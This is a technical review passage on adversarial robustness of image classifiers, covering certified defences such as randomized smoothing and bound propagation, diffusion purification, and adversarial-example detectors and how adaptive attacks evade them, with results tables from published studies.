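Certified defences give a proven lower bound on robust accuracy, whereas attacks give only an upper bound. Certified accuracy at radius r is the share of test images that a classifier labels correctly and whose label provably stays the same under any change smaller than r. It also falls as perturbations grow, but part of the fall comes from limits of the proof method rather than from the classifier.

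### Randomised smoothing

The most widely used certificate comes from Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*. Their method turns any classifier, called the base classifier, into a smoothed one:

1. Make many copies of the image, and add fresh Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every value in each copy.
2. Run the base classifier on all the copies and count the labels.
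3. Return the most common label, or abstain if the vote is too close.
4. Use the counts to estimate pA, the probability of the most common label under noise, and pB, the probability of the runner-up.

The smoothed classifier's label then can't change under any perturbation with an ℓ2 length below

**R = σ/2 · (Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))**

Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the value that a standard Gaussian variable stays below with probability p. Suppose σ = 0.5, and the base classifier labels 90% of the noisy copies "frog" and 10% "deer". Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.1) is −1.28, so the radius is 0.25 × 2.56, or about 0.64.

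The proof bounds the damage a perturbation δ could do, given only these probabilities for the base classifier. With two classes, the worst case is a classifier that divides the space with a flat boundary at right angles to δ. There, the perturbation lowers the probability of "frog" from pA to Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − ‖δ‖/σ), where ‖δ‖ is the ℓ2 length of δ. In the example, a perturbation of length 0.5 lowers the probability from 90% to 61%, and one of length 0.64 lowers it to 50%, where the vote is tied.

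The noise is much larger than the perturbations it protects against. On a CIFAR-10 image, noise with σ = 0.5 typically has an ℓ2 length of about 28, over 40 times the certified radius. The base classifier therefore has to recognise very noisy images, and Cohen and colleagues trained theirs on images with the same level of noise.

### More noise certifies larger radii but fewer images

Cohen and colleagues measured certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 with four noise levels, using a 110-layer residual network.

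| ℓ2 radius | σ = 0.12 | σ = 0.25 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 83% | 77% | 66% | 47% |
| 0.25 | 60% | 61% | 55% | 41% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 42% | 43% | 34% |
| 0.75 | 0% | 25% | 32% | 28% |
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 22% | 22% |
| 1.5 | 0% | 0% | 8% | 14% |

Each increase in σ lowers the start of the curve and extends its end, because the radius is proportional to σ but pA falls as the noise hides more of the picture. For example, the base classifier might label a picture correctly on 99% of copies at σ = 0.25, 90% at σ = 0.5 and 60% at σ = 1.0. The radii would be 0.58, 0.64 and 0.25, so σ = 0.5 gives the largest. For a clearer picture, labelled correctly on 99.9%, 99% and 95% of copies, the radii would be 0.77, 1.16 and 1.64, so σ = 1.0 gives the largest. A picture that the classifier gets wrong on most copies at σ = 1.0 counts as an error at every radius, including zero.

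### Why the curve drops to zero

At σ = 0.25, certified accuracy falls from 25% at a radius of 0.75 to zero at 1.0. This drop comes from the number of noisy copies. Nobody can compute pA exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues use a lower limit that holds with 99.9% confidence. Even if all n copies get the same label, the most that this allows us to conclude is that pA is at least 0.001^(1/n). The largest radius that n copies can certify is therefore

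**R = σ · Φ⁻¹(0.001^(1/n))**

With 100,000 noisy copies of an image, randomized smoothing can certify a radius of at most about 3.8σ, which is 0.95 at σ = 0.25 and 1.9 at σ = 0.5. A million copies would raise this limit only to about 4.3σ. Certification with 100,000 copies already took 15 seconds for one CIFAR-10 image and 110 seconds for one ImageNet image.

The sudden drop looks like the collapse of adversarially trained MNIST networks just beyond their training budget, but the causes differ. On MNIST, an attack found real errors. Here, the proof doesn't cover larger distances, where the smoothed classifier may still be right. Cohen and colleagues constructed a classifier whose predicted label never changes but whose certified radius is close to zero. Still, no formula can certify a larger radius if pA and pB are all we know about the base classifier.

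### Better base classifiers and adaptive noise

A base classifier that handles noise better raises certified accuracy at every radius. *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues, 2022) puts a diffusion model in front of an ordinary classifier to remove the noise from each copy. With the classifier fine-tuned on denoised images, certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 79.3% at a radius of 0.25, 65.5% at 0.5 and 48.7% at 0.75, all with σ = 0.25. At a radius of 1.0 it was 35.5%, with σ = 0.5. Some of the improvement comes from pretraining the classifier on a larger image collection. *Confidence-aware Denoised Fine-tuning of Off-the-shelf Models for Certified Robustness* (Jang, 2024) improves the fine-tuning by leaving out denoised images that no longer show the original object, and reports the best results of any denoising method at every ℓ2 radius.

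The best noise level differs between images, so it makes sense to choose it separately for each one, but an attacker might then alter the image to change the chosen level. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) therefore uses two smoothed networks, one to choose the noise level and one to classify the image with it. Each has its own certified radius, and the final radius is the smaller of the two. The table compares this method with fixed noise on CIFAR-10, using 10,000 noisy copies per image.

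| ℓ2 radius | σ = 0.25 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1.0 | Adaptive noise, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 86.6% | 73.5% | 48.0% | 70.5% |
| 0.5 | 57.0% | 49.5% | 32.2% | 45.3% |
| 0.75 | 35.3% | 38.2% | 25.2% | 34.2% |
| 1.25 | 0% | 19.5% | 14.5% | 17.8% |
| 1.75 | 0% | 0% | 7.3% | 8.8% |
| 2.0 | 0% | 0% | 4.9% | 6.7% |

Adaptive noise beats σ = 1.0 at every radius in the table. It does slightly worse than σ = 0.5 up to a radius of 1.25, even though the fixed-noise classifiers had no fine-tuning, but it certifies some images at larger radii where σ = 0.5 certifies none. The compromise works better on ImageNet, where adaptive noise has 74.0% clean accuracy, against 74.4% for σ = 0.5, and certifies 17.0% of images at a radius of 2.0, where σ = 0.5 certifies none.

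Researchers often summarise a certified curve by its average certified radius. Sun, Mao and colleagues (2024), in *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing*, proved that a trivial classifier can have an arbitrarily large average. For example, with σ = 2 and 100,000 noisy copies, a classifier that calls every CIFAR-10 picture a frog certifies a radius of 7.6 on the 10% of pictures that are frogs, which gives an average of 0.76. Cohen and colleagues' network at σ = 0.25 averages about 0.4. Sun, Mao and colleagues also found that training methods that raised the average made classifiers consistently less robust on hard images.

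### The dimension barrier in the ℓ∞ norm

Gaussian smoothing certifies a ball in the ℓ2 norm. An ℓ∞ budget of ε allows every change inside a cube, whose corners are at an ℓ2 distance of ε√d from the original image if the image has d values. Cohen and colleagues proved that pA and pB alone can't certify any change outside the ball, so certifying the ℓ∞ budget requires a ball that contains the whole cube.

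Certifying an ℓ∞ budget through an ℓ2 guarantee requires a radius √d times the budget, where d is the number of values in an image. For CIFAR-10, √d is about 55, so a budget of 2/255 requires a radius of 0.43 and 8/255 requires 1.74. The fine-tuned classifier of Carlini and colleagues certifies 65.5% of images at a radius of 0.5, and therefore at least that many at 2/255. At 8/255, the adaptive method certifies at least 8.8%. Standard-size ImageNet images have 150,528 values, so a budget of 4/255 requires a radius of 6.1. The largest radius that smoothing can certify with σ = 1.0 and 10,000 copies is 3.2, which is too small for that budget.

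Higher resolution doesn't necessarily shrink the certified ℓ∞ budget. Suppose we double the width and height of an image and let the classifier average each block of four pixels before using it. Averaging halves the noise, so we can double σ without changing what the classifier sees, which doubles the certified ℓ2 radius. √d also doubles, so the certified ℓ∞ budget, which is the ℓ2 radius divided by √d, stays the same.

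This works only if the classifier can withstand the extra noise. *Hidden Cost of Randomized Smoothing* (2020) modelled the region a class occupies as simple geometric shapes and found that the largest certifiable radius shrinks as the number of dimensions grows. Suppose the region is a ball of radius 1 in 3,072 dimensions. Once σ exceeds about 0.018, most noisy copies of the centre land outside the ball. The certified radius at the centre is therefore at most about 0.07 with 100,000 copies, although the nearest error is at a distance of 1.

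### Certified training by bound propagation

Another kind of certificate works directly in the ℓ∞ norm and needs no random samples. It follows the whole set of permitted images through the network and computes a range for every number along the way. The simplest version is interval bound propagation, or IBP, which *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) describes as central to all recent leading methods of certified training. It represents each range by a centre μ and a radius r:

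1. At the input, each pixel value has its original value as the centre and ε as the radius.
2. A linear layer with weights W and offsets b changes the centre to Wμ + b and the radius to |W|r, where |W| contains the absolute values of the weights.
3. A ReLU unit, which replaces negative numbers with zero, does the same to both ends of the range.
4. At the output, the image is certified if the lowest possible score of the correct class is above the highest possible score of every other class.

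Certified training minimises the loss at these worst-case bounds instead of the loss on an attacked image. The bounds always hold, but they are loose because IBP treats each range as independent of the others. Suppose a network has two inputs, x₁ = 0.6 and x₂ = 0.2. One ReLU unit receives x₁ + x₂, another receives x₁ − x₂, and the margin of the correct class is the sum of their outputs minus 0.7. On the clean input, the margin is 0.8 + 0.4 − 0.7 = 0.5.

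| ε | True lowest margin | Lowest margin according to IBP |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| 0.2 | 0.1 | −0.3 |

An attacker who lowers x₂ reduces one unit's output but raises the other's, so only x₁ matters. IBP bounds each unit separately, as if both could reach their lowest values at once. The resulting error is 2ε, so it grows with the budget, and at ε = 0.2 the certificate fails although no harmful change exists. In a deep network, each layer can widen the ranges it receives from the previous layer.

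Larger budgets also make more ReLU units unstable, meaning that their input range includes both positive and negative numbers. More precise methods can track a unit exactly if its input stays positive, because the unit passes that input on unchanged. But even these methods have to use an approximation for unstable units, which includes impossible outputs.

Training can tighten the bounds, but this restricts what the network can learn. Cohen and colleagues quote a 2018 study by Wong and colleagues, which found that certified networks were often so constrained that many weights became exactly zero. In Dong and colleagues' benchmark, the network with certified training at 2/255 was similarly limited, with the lowest clean accuracy of the eight CIFAR-10 networks. Under attack, however, it lost about 4 points of accuracy for each extra 1/255 of perturbation, slightly fewer than the network with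 standard adversarial training. The certificate may therefore weaken quickly at larger perturbations even though accuracy under attack declines at an ordinary rate.

### Diffusion purification

Purification also uses noise, but usually without a certificate. *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2022) introduced the best-known version, DiffPure. DiffPure adds a moderate amount of noise to the image, uses a diffusion model to remove it over many small steps, and passes the result to an ordinary classifier. The noise should hide the attacker's perturbation, and the diffusion model should restore a normal picture of the same object.

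Nie and colleagues proved that the distributions of clean and attacked images become more alike as the noise increases. An observer who knows both the clean image and the perturbation, and has to decide from a noisy copy whether the perturbation is there, can be right with probability at most Φ(‖δ‖/2σ). For a perturbation that moves every CIFAR-10 value by 8/255, this probability is 96% at σ = 0.5 and 81% at σ = 1.0. At 16/255, it takes twice as much noise to hide the perturbation equally well.

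The purifier doesn't need to hide the perturbation this completely, since it only has to restore the right object. But more noise also removes the details that identify the object. Carlini and colleagues measured this on CIFAR-10 by adding noise to unattacked images, removing it and classifying the results. They compared a single denoising pass with an 18-step method that adds no new noise during denoising.

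| Noise level | Wide ResNet, one pass | Wide ResNet, 18 steps | Transformer, one pass | Transformer, 18 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.2% | 95.2% | 97.9% | 97.9% |
| σ = 0.25 | 81.3% | 85.0% | 84.9% | 86.1% |
| σ = 0.5 | 64.0% | 73.0% | 71.6% | 73.1% |
| σ = 1.0 | 35.8% | 53.8% | 50.8% | 54.0% |

Better denoising helps, especially with strong noise, but it can't recover details that the noise has erased. A diffusion model that adds fresh noise at each step often generates realistic replacements that may belong to a different object.

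Studies of DiffPure under attack found the same conflict. *ADBM* (2024) reports that adding more noise steadily lowered clean accuracy and raised robust accuracy. *DiffAttack* (2023) found that robust accuracy at 8/255 was highest with a moderate amount of noise, because too much noise made the classifier fail even on clean images. *NADD* (2026) identifies this trade-off as a limit on how well purification can resist stronger attacks.

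### How robust is purification?

Nie and colleagues reported that DiffPure had up to 5.4 points more robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 than the best adversarial training of the time. Later tests found much lower robust accuracy for DiffPure. *ADBM* measured 45.8% at 8/255, and *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) also found that DiffPure did worse than first reported when the attack used exact gradients.

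Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024) found in *DiffBreak* that the early figures were high because the tests had errors in their gradients and usually purified each attacked image only once. Purification is random, so an image may be classified correctly on one attempt and wrongly on the next. If the defence classifies an image correctly 90% of the time, the chance that it does so ten times in a row is only 35%. This matters wherever an attacker can submit the same image repeatedly, as with a spam filter.

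After correcting both problems, Kassis and colleagues tested DiffPure on 256 images from each dataset.

| Dataset and ℓ∞ budget | Correct on every attempt | Correct by majority vote |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 17.2% | 39.5% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | 12.1% | 29.7% |

The tests used ten attempts per image on CIFAR-10 and eight on ImageNet. The CIFAR-10 majority figure is uncertain by about six points either way because there were so few images, but it is still far below the 73.7% of the best adversarially trained network on RobustBench. Kassis and colleagues argue that an attacker can mislead the diffusion model because it is also a neural network, so its output may not be a normal picture of the original object. When they limited the changes to an image by visibility instead of by a norm, DiffPure's accuracy fell to about 3% on CIFAR-10 and zero on ImageNet, even with majority voting.

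*TARO* (2026) reports 90.1% accuracy on CIFAR-10 for a newer purifier against this last kind of change, where a version of DiffPure scored zero. DiffPure's history is a reason for caution about this result until other researchers have attacked the new method.

None of these re-evaluations gives a full accuracy curve. The noise measurements suggest that purification should become less effective as the perturbation budget grows, because a fixed amount of noise hides less of a larger perturbation and adding more noise lowers clean accuracy. They don't show whether the decline is gradual or sudden.

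### Certified curves and attacked curves

Certified accuracy is a lower bound on a classifier's robust accuracy, while accuracy under attack is an upper bound, so adversarial training's large apparent advantage over smoothing at medium distances may overstate the real one. The table compares the best certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 among the classifiers above with the accuracy of Rebuffi and colleagues' adversarially trained network under Tramèr's attack. The certified figures are ranges because the published radii don't match Tramèr's exactly.

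| ℓ2 size | Best certified accuracy | Adversarially trained network under attack |
|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 35% to 49% | 66% |
| 1.35 | 14% to 20% | 36% |
| 2.0 | about 7% | 10% |

The middle column is a lower bound on the true robust accuracy of the smoothed classifiers, and the right-hand column is an upper bound on that of the adversarially trained network. Some of the gap may therefore come from robustness that wasn't proved or errors that the attacks missed, and the rest may be a real difference between the classifiers. The table doesn't show how much of the gap is real.

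The gap is wider in the ℓ∞ norm, where smoothing guarantees 65.5% accuracy at 2/255 and 8.8% at 8/255, while the adversarially trained networks described earlier reach 85% and 73.7% under attack. Much of this difference arises because the ℓ∞ cube of allowed perturbations has to fit inside the ℓ2 ball that smoothing certifies. Attacking the smoothed classifier at 8/255 would show how far its accuracy under attack exceeds the certified 8.8%.

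## Do detectors work better on larger perturbations?

A detector only has to tell altered images from natural ones and reject them, without working out what the altered images originally showed. Larger perturbations should make this easier, and they often do when the attacker ignores the detector. But when the attacker also targets the detector, a larger perturbation budget mostly helps the attacker.

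### Why larger changes might be easier to detect

Many detectors compute a score from an image and reject the image if the score is unusual. Suppose the score has a standard deviation of 1 among natural images, and an attack always raises it by 0.25 for each 1/255 of perturbation. If the threshold is halfway between the average scores of natural and altered images, and there are equal numbers of each, the detector is right 69% of the time at 4/255, 84% at 8/255 and 98% at 16/255.

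An attack might leave such a trace because natural images fill only a tiny part of the space of possible images, and most changes move an image out of that part. *GeoDetect* (Hasanebrahimi, Huang and colleagues, 2026) makes this argument for models that process both images and text. Those models represent natural inputs as lists of numbers that vary mostly along a few directions, and attacks push the representations along other directions. If the push is unrelated to the natural variation, the average squared distance to natural examples rises by the square of the push's length, so doubling the push quadruples the rise.

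Once an attacker can turn every picture the same grey, a classifier can only guess, but a detector can reject the grey pictures. If the detector accepted only natural images, the attacker would have to turn one natural image into another instead of moving both to their midpoint. For the CIFAR-10 training images, this would raise the smallest perturbation budget that guarantees an error from about 27/255 to 54/255. Tramèr's theorem, which links detection at ε to classification at ε/2, has the same factor of two.

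These arguments are about the size of a change, but ε is only an upper limit on that size. An attacker with a budget of 16/255 may still make a change of 4/255 if larger ones are easier to detect. So the robust accuracy of a fixed detector and classifier can't rise with the budget, even if rejecting an altered image counts as a success. The same is true of a classifier alone. A larger budget also lets the attacker search for large changes that leave the detector's score unchanged.

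### Early detectors and their failure

Metzen, Genewein and colleagues (2017), in *On Detecting Adversarial Perturbations*, attached a small detector network to a middle layer of a CIFAR-10 classifier. They trained the detector on equal numbers of natural and attacked images, with ℓ∞ perturbations of 1/255 to 4/255 and ℓ2 perturbations of about 0.08 to 0.31. The attacks targeted only the classifier.

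Larger perturbations were generally easier to detect. The detector was right more than 80% of the time on every attack that cut the classifier's accuracy below 30%, and more than 90% of the time on those that cut it below 10%. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. A detector trained on small perturbations also worked reasonably well on larger ones, but one trained on large perturbations did not work as well on smaller ones.

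Metzen and colleagues then let the attacker use the detector's gradient. At each step, the attack moved the image partly in the direction that raised the classifier's loss and partly in the direction that made the detector's output look normal. With 30% or 40% of the step aimed at the detector, the detector's accuracy fell almost to 50%, while the classifier's accuracy stayed below 30%. The perturbation limit was 1/255, the smallest in the study.

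Training the detector against this combined attack raised its accuracy above 70% for every mixture of the two aims. But in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) bypassed ten published detection methods with attacks designed for them. In *Adversarial Example Detection and Classification with Asymmetrical Adversarial Training*, Yin, Rohde and Kolouri (2019) list Metzen and colleagues' detector among those that proved much weaker than first reported, and say that strong attacks also defeat its hardened version.

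A larger perturbation budget can help an attacker evade detection. *A Mimetic Detector for Adversarial Image Perturbations* (2026) describes a detector that needs no training and measures how sharply an image varies from pixel to pixel. The paper acknowledges that an attacker can keep this measure close to its normal value by accepting a lower success rate or using a larger ℓ∞ budget. Even without targeting the detector, PGD changed the measure less than the one-step attack did and fooled the classifier more often.

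### Measuring the distance from natural data

Two well-known detectors directly measure how unusual an image's internal features are.

The Mahalanobis detector measures how far an input's features are from the average for natural images, in units of the standard deviation of natural features in each direction. If that standard deviation is 10 in one direction and 0.5 in another, a shift of 2 from the average is only 0.2 standard deviations in the first direction but four in the second.

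The local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) detector uses the distances r₁ to rₖ from an image to its k nearest natural neighbours, where rₖ is the largest:

**LID = −1 / (average of ln(rᵢ / rₖ))**

Neighbour distances of 1, 2, 3 and 4 give a LID of about 1.7, and distances of 3.4, 3.6, 3.8 and 4 give about 12.5. In the second case, all the neighbours are almost equally far away, which is typical of a point outside the region where natural images cluster.

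In *Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training*, Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2020) tested both detectors. They set each threshold to reject at most 1% of the clean images that the classifier labelled correctly. They counted an image as an error if the system accepted it and labelled it wrongly.

| Dataset and ℓ∞ budget | Error with LID | Error with Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|
| SVHN, 0.03 | 91.0% | 73.0% |
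| SVHN, 0.06 | 93.1% | 79.5% |
| CIFAR-10, 0.03 | 99.0% | 94.1% |
| CIFAR-10, 0.06 | 99.2% | 95.3% |

Neither detector did better at the larger budget of 0.06 (roughly 15/255) than at 0.03 (roughly 8/255). The errors rose only slightly because they were already so high.

Both detectors worked on images very far from natural data. When Stutz and colleagues started from random noise and altered it to make the classifier confident, the Mahalanobis detector accepted none of the resulting images on SVHN and 2.4% on CIFAR-10. LID accepted 8.6% on SVHN and 0.1% on CIFAR-10. Distance from natural data is therefore a useful signal, but an attacker who starts from a real photograph can stay close enough to avoid detection.

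Detectors can even rate attacked images as less suspicious than clean ones. In *Learning to Verify*, Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026) attacked both a classifier and a simplified Mahalanobis detector's score at 8/255. With the threshold set to reject 5% of clean images, the detector caught none of the successful attacks on CIFAR-10 and 1.4% on SVHN. On CIFAR-10, a randomly chosen clean image would have a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen attacked one over 99% of the time.

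### Confidence-calibrated adversarial training

Stutz and colleagues suggest that adversarial training fails beyond its budget because it demands confident predictions everywhere inside it. A confident prediction of "frog" can't continue indefinitely, because the image eventually reaches pictures of other things. A prediction that gives every class the same probability can continue anywhere. Their method, confidence-calibrated adversarial training, therefore teaches the network to become less confident as the perturbation grows:

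1. Keep half the images in each batch unaltered, with their usual labels.
2. Alter the other half with an attack that makes the network as confident as possible in any wrong class.
3. For each altered image, mix the correct label with a uniform distribution, which gives all K classes the same probability.
4. After training, reject any image whose highest class probability is below a threshold.

The mixture in step 3 depends on the size of the perturbation:

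**target = λ · (correct label) + (1 − λ) · (1/K for every class), where λ = (1 − ‖δ‖∞/ε)¹⁰**

With ten classes, the target probability of the correct class is 100% for an unaltered image, 41% at a tenth of the budget, just over 10% at half of it, and exactly 10% at the full budget, the same as for every other class. The target is almost flat over the outer half of the permitted region, so little in the training pushes the network to become confident again just beyond the edge. When Stutz and colleagues gradually blended a 2 into a 7 on MNIST, their network's confidence stayed low between the two digits, while a network with ordinary adversarial training was confident throughout.

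Fading labels also help when the perturbation budget is large enough to reach images of another class. In a simple example, 75% of the data are at x = 0 with label A, and 25% are at x = ε with label B. Adversarial training moves each point onto the other but keeps its label. Label A is then more common than B even at x = ε, so the best classifier predicts A everywhere and is wrong on 25% of clean data. With fading labels, a point moved the full distance ε is labeled A or B with equal probability. The clean examples then determine the best prediction at each point, and the classifier gets both right.

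### The original results

Stutz and colleagues trained networks at one budget and attacked them at that budget and a larger one. They let every method reject low-confidence images, again with at most 1% of correctly classified clean images rejected. The first column of errors is for adversarial training that leaves half of each batch clean, as their own method does. The second is for training on attacked images only.

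| Dataset and ℓ∞ budget | Adversarial training, half clean | Adversarial training, all attacked | Confidence-calibrated training |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 (trained) | 1.7% | 1.7% | 7.4% |
| MNIST, 0.4 | 100% | 100% | 11.9% |
| SVHN, 0.03 (trained) | 56.0% | 48.3% | 39.1% |
| SVHN, 0.06 | 88.4% | 87.1% | 53.1% |
| CIFAR-10, 0.03 (trained) | 62.7% | 59.9% | 68.4% |
| CIFAR-10, 0.06 | 93.7% | 90.3% | 92.4% |

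On MNIST, the calibrated network did slightly worse at the training budget but avoided the collapse in accuracy just beyond it. On SVHN, it did better at both budgets, and doubling the budget added 14 points of error instead of 32. On CIFAR-10, the advantage disappeared. Its error was already 68.4% within the training budget, so it had not learned to give low confidence to most attacked images there and had little learned behavior to extend to larger perturbations.

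Its error on clean CIFAR-10 images, before any rejection, was 10.1%, compared with 16.6% for the half-clean version of standard adversarial training. It also did better in the ℓ2 norm, which neither network had trained on. At an ℓ2 budget of 2, its error on CIFAR-10 was 52.2%, compared with 98.4% for the other network.

Differences between attack runs already suggested that the attacks might be missing errors. Stutz and colleagues ran seven attacks with 84 restarts in total and counted an image as an error if any run succeeded. On SVHN at the training budget, the best single run against the calibrated network produced 23.6% error, and all the runs together produced 39.1%. For the half-clean adversarially trained network, the figures were 52.1% and 56.0%. When different runs find such different errors, more runs or better attacks will probably find others.

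### Re-evaluation with stronger attacks

*Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection* (Chen, Raghuram and colleagues, 2023) repeated the comparison with new adaptive attacks. In the version of the test shown here, an image counts as a loss if the system misclassifies or rejects the clean version, or if any permitted change makes the system accept a wrong label. Rejecting an altered image adds no loss, however small the change, so the loss is one minus robust accuracy with rejection. The other two methods in the table also reject low-confidence images.

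| Dataset and ℓ∞ budget | Adversarial training | TRADES | Confidence-calibrated training |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 (trained) | 0.084 | 0.060 | 0.168 |
| MNIST, 0.4 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.245 |
| SVHN, 8/255 (trained) | 0.539 | 0.471 | 0.547 |
| SVHN, 16/255 | 0.882 | 0.874 | 0.945 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 (trained) | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.723 |
| CIFAR-10, 16/255 | 0.895 | 0.849 | 0.912 |

At the larger budget, the calibrated method no longer has an advantage on SVHN. It loses on 94.5% of images, compared with 53.1% in the original test, and does worse than both alternatives. On CIFAR-10, it is well behind at 8/255 and slightly behind at 16/255.

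The two tests differ on SVHN and CIFAR-10, where Chen and colleagues used slightly larger budgets and let each method reject 5% of correctly classified clean images instead of 1%. The extra rejections add at most a few points to the loss, and the stricter threshold should otherwise make the attacker's task harder. Neither difference can explain the 41-point rise on SVHN. Chen and colleagues attribute the method's poorer performance to their stronger attacks.

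On MNIST, the calibrated method kept its advantage at a perturbation budget of 0.4. It withstood the attacks on about three quarters of the digits, while the two alternatives withstood them on none.

### Adversarially trained detectors

Another approach is to train the detector itself against attacks, as Yin and colleagues did with a separate detector for each class. The detector for frogs learns to accept natural frogs and reject everything else, including pictures of other things that an attacker has altered to look acceptable. For class k, the objective is

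**minimise over θₖ: E₍ₓ ₙₒₜ ᵢₙ ₖ₎ [ maximum over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(hₖ(x + δ), 0) ] + E₍ₓ ᵢₙ ₖ₎ [ L(hₖ(x), 1) ]**

where hₖ is the detector's output, 1 means "accept" and 0 means "reject". The attack alters only images from other classes, so Yin and colleagues call this asymmetrical adversarial training. The ten detectors can also replace the classifier. The system then picks the class whose detector has the highest output, and rejects the image if even that output is too low.

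Yin and colleagues measured each detector's AUC, the probability that a random natural image from the detector's class scores higher than a random attacked image from another class. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The attacks targeted the detectors directly.

| Detectors | Training budget | Test budget | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, first detector | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.9996 |
| MNIST, first detector | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.9944 |
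| CIFAR-10, first detector | 8/255 | 2/255 | 0.984 |
| CIFAR-10, first detector | 8/255 | 8/255 | 0.923 |
| CIFAR-10, average of all ten | 2/255 | 2/255 | 0.980 |
| CIFAR-10, average of all ten | 8/255 | 8/255 | 0.894 |

In every comparison, detection gets worse as the attacker's budget grows, even when the detector is trained at the larger budget (last two rows). Training at the larger budget, 8/255, was also harder. It had not converged after 20,000 updates, and it slightly reduced the first detector's ability to separate natural images.

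For perturbations beyond the training budget, the results again differ between digits and photographs. On MNIST, an adversarially trained classifier by Mądry and colleagues had 8% error at its training budget of 0.3 and 94% at 0.4, while the system of ten detectors, also trained at 0.3, remained robust at 0.4. On CIFAR-10, the corresponding classifier's error rose more gradually, from 53% at 8/255 to 71% at 12/255, and the ten-detector system had similar error rates.

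Yin and colleagues also measured how large a perturbation has to be to get past the detectors when they accept 95% of natural images. On CIFAR-10, the average ℓ2 size was 1.5, compared with 1.1 for the best earlier detector. On MNIST, it was 5.65, compared with 3.68. They describe these figures as imprecise because the smallest change is hard to find. They also chose their CIFAR-10 detectors using the test images, which may have inflated the results. Running ten networks made the system about ten times slower than a single classifier.

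### Detectors from 2026

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification*, tested a detector against adaptive attacks at several budgets. It uses the classifier's margin, here the highest class score minus the second highest. To change the label, an attacker has to move the image across a boundary where the margin is zero. If the attacker has a small ℓ2 budget, the altered image can't be far past that boundary, so its margin is small too. The exact limit is

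**margin of an attacked image ≤ √2 · L · ε**

where L is the Lipschitz constant, the most that the list of class scores can change per unit of change in the image. The detector rejects every image whose margin is below this limit. With L = 1, the limit is 0.14 at ε = 0.1 and 0.71 at ε = 0.5. A clean image with a margin of 0.5 passes at the smaller budget but not at the larger one. The detector can therefore keep catching attacks as the budget grows, but only by rejecting more clean images.

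For SortNet, a network designed to have a Lipschitz constant of 1, this rule provably catches every successful attack within the budget. On CIFAR-10, it rejected 10.5% of clean images at ε = 0.1, 31.5% at 0.3, 58.5% at 0.5 and 95.0% at 1.0.

No useful value of L is known for ordinary networks, so Zhang and colleagues estimate it near each image by altering the image slightly and measuring how the margin changes. The table shows results for one version of their detector on an ordinary CIFAR-10 network. The last column gives results for the clean test on the same type of network after adversarial training at an ℓ2 budget of 0.5.

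| ℓ2 budget | Adaptive attack's success against the classifier | Successful attacks caught | Clean images rejected | Clean images rejected after adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 11.4% | 100% | 15.6% | 4.0% |
| 0.1 | 26.1% | 100% | 29.9% | 7.6% |
| 0.3 | 80.7% | 100% | 75.8% | 20.0% |
| 0.5 | 98.5% | 100% | 93.6% | 32.2% |

The perfect detection rate is misleading on its own, because at 0.5 the detector rejects almost every image. Robust accuracy with rejection can't be higher than the share of clean images that the detector accepts, which falls from 84.4% to 6.4%. Adversarial training raises the share accepted at 0.5 to 67.8%. An adversarially trained network that Scionis and colleagues tested correctly labelled 70.3% of attacked images at that budget without rejecting any, although it had a different design.

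On ImageNet, the same detector caught at least 97% of successful adaptive attacks at each budget tested. It rejected 9.4% of clean images at an ℓ2 budget of 0.1 and 53.5% at 1.0. It was less practical in the ℓ∞ norm, where it rejected 90.5% of clean CIFAR-10 images at a budget of just 2/255.

The adaptive attack optimized for the largest possible margin for the wrong class. It did not also optimize for lowering the detector's estimate of L, which helps set the rejection limit. An attack that did both might get past the detector more often on ordinary networks, but the guarantee for SortNet would not change.

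Zhang and colleagues also tested two other detectors against attacks that targeted only the classifier. ContraNet generates an image of the predicted class and compares it with the input. It caught 87.0%, 87.8%, 74.6% and 85.0% of attacks at the four budgets in the table, while rejecting 9% of clean CIFAR-10 images. A²D measures how small a change would alter an image's label, because attacked images tend to lie close to a decision boundary. On ImageNet, its detection rate rose from 89.5% at a budget of 0.1 to 93.1% at 1.0, with 11.2% of clean images rejected. So even when the attacker ignores the detector, larger perturbations can make detection only slightly easier, or no easier at all.

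Other recent detectors have been tested against adaptive attacks at only one ℓ∞ budget. *GraphRectify* (2026), which transfers a detector from one network to another, uses 8/255 for both training and testing. Vashagh and Razavi-Far use the same budget for their detector, which adds a second network, the verifier, that starts as a copy of the classifier. They train the verifier to recover the correct label of attacked images, and reject an image if the verifier assigns too low a probability to the classifier's label. At a threshold that rejects 5% of clean images, the detector caught 39% of successful adaptive attacks on CIFAR-10 and 42% on SVHN. Without the verifier's adversarial training, it caught almost none on CIFAR-10.

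The verifier is therefore an adversarially trained classifier in a different role, and there is little reason to expect it to avoid the usual drop in accuracy at larger perturbations. It already fails on a type of perturbation it was not trained on. It caught 2.7% of successful attacks on CIFAR-10 with an ℓ2 budget of 3, a lower rate than the 5% at which it was set to reject clean images.

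## How much does the option to reject an input gain, and at what cost?

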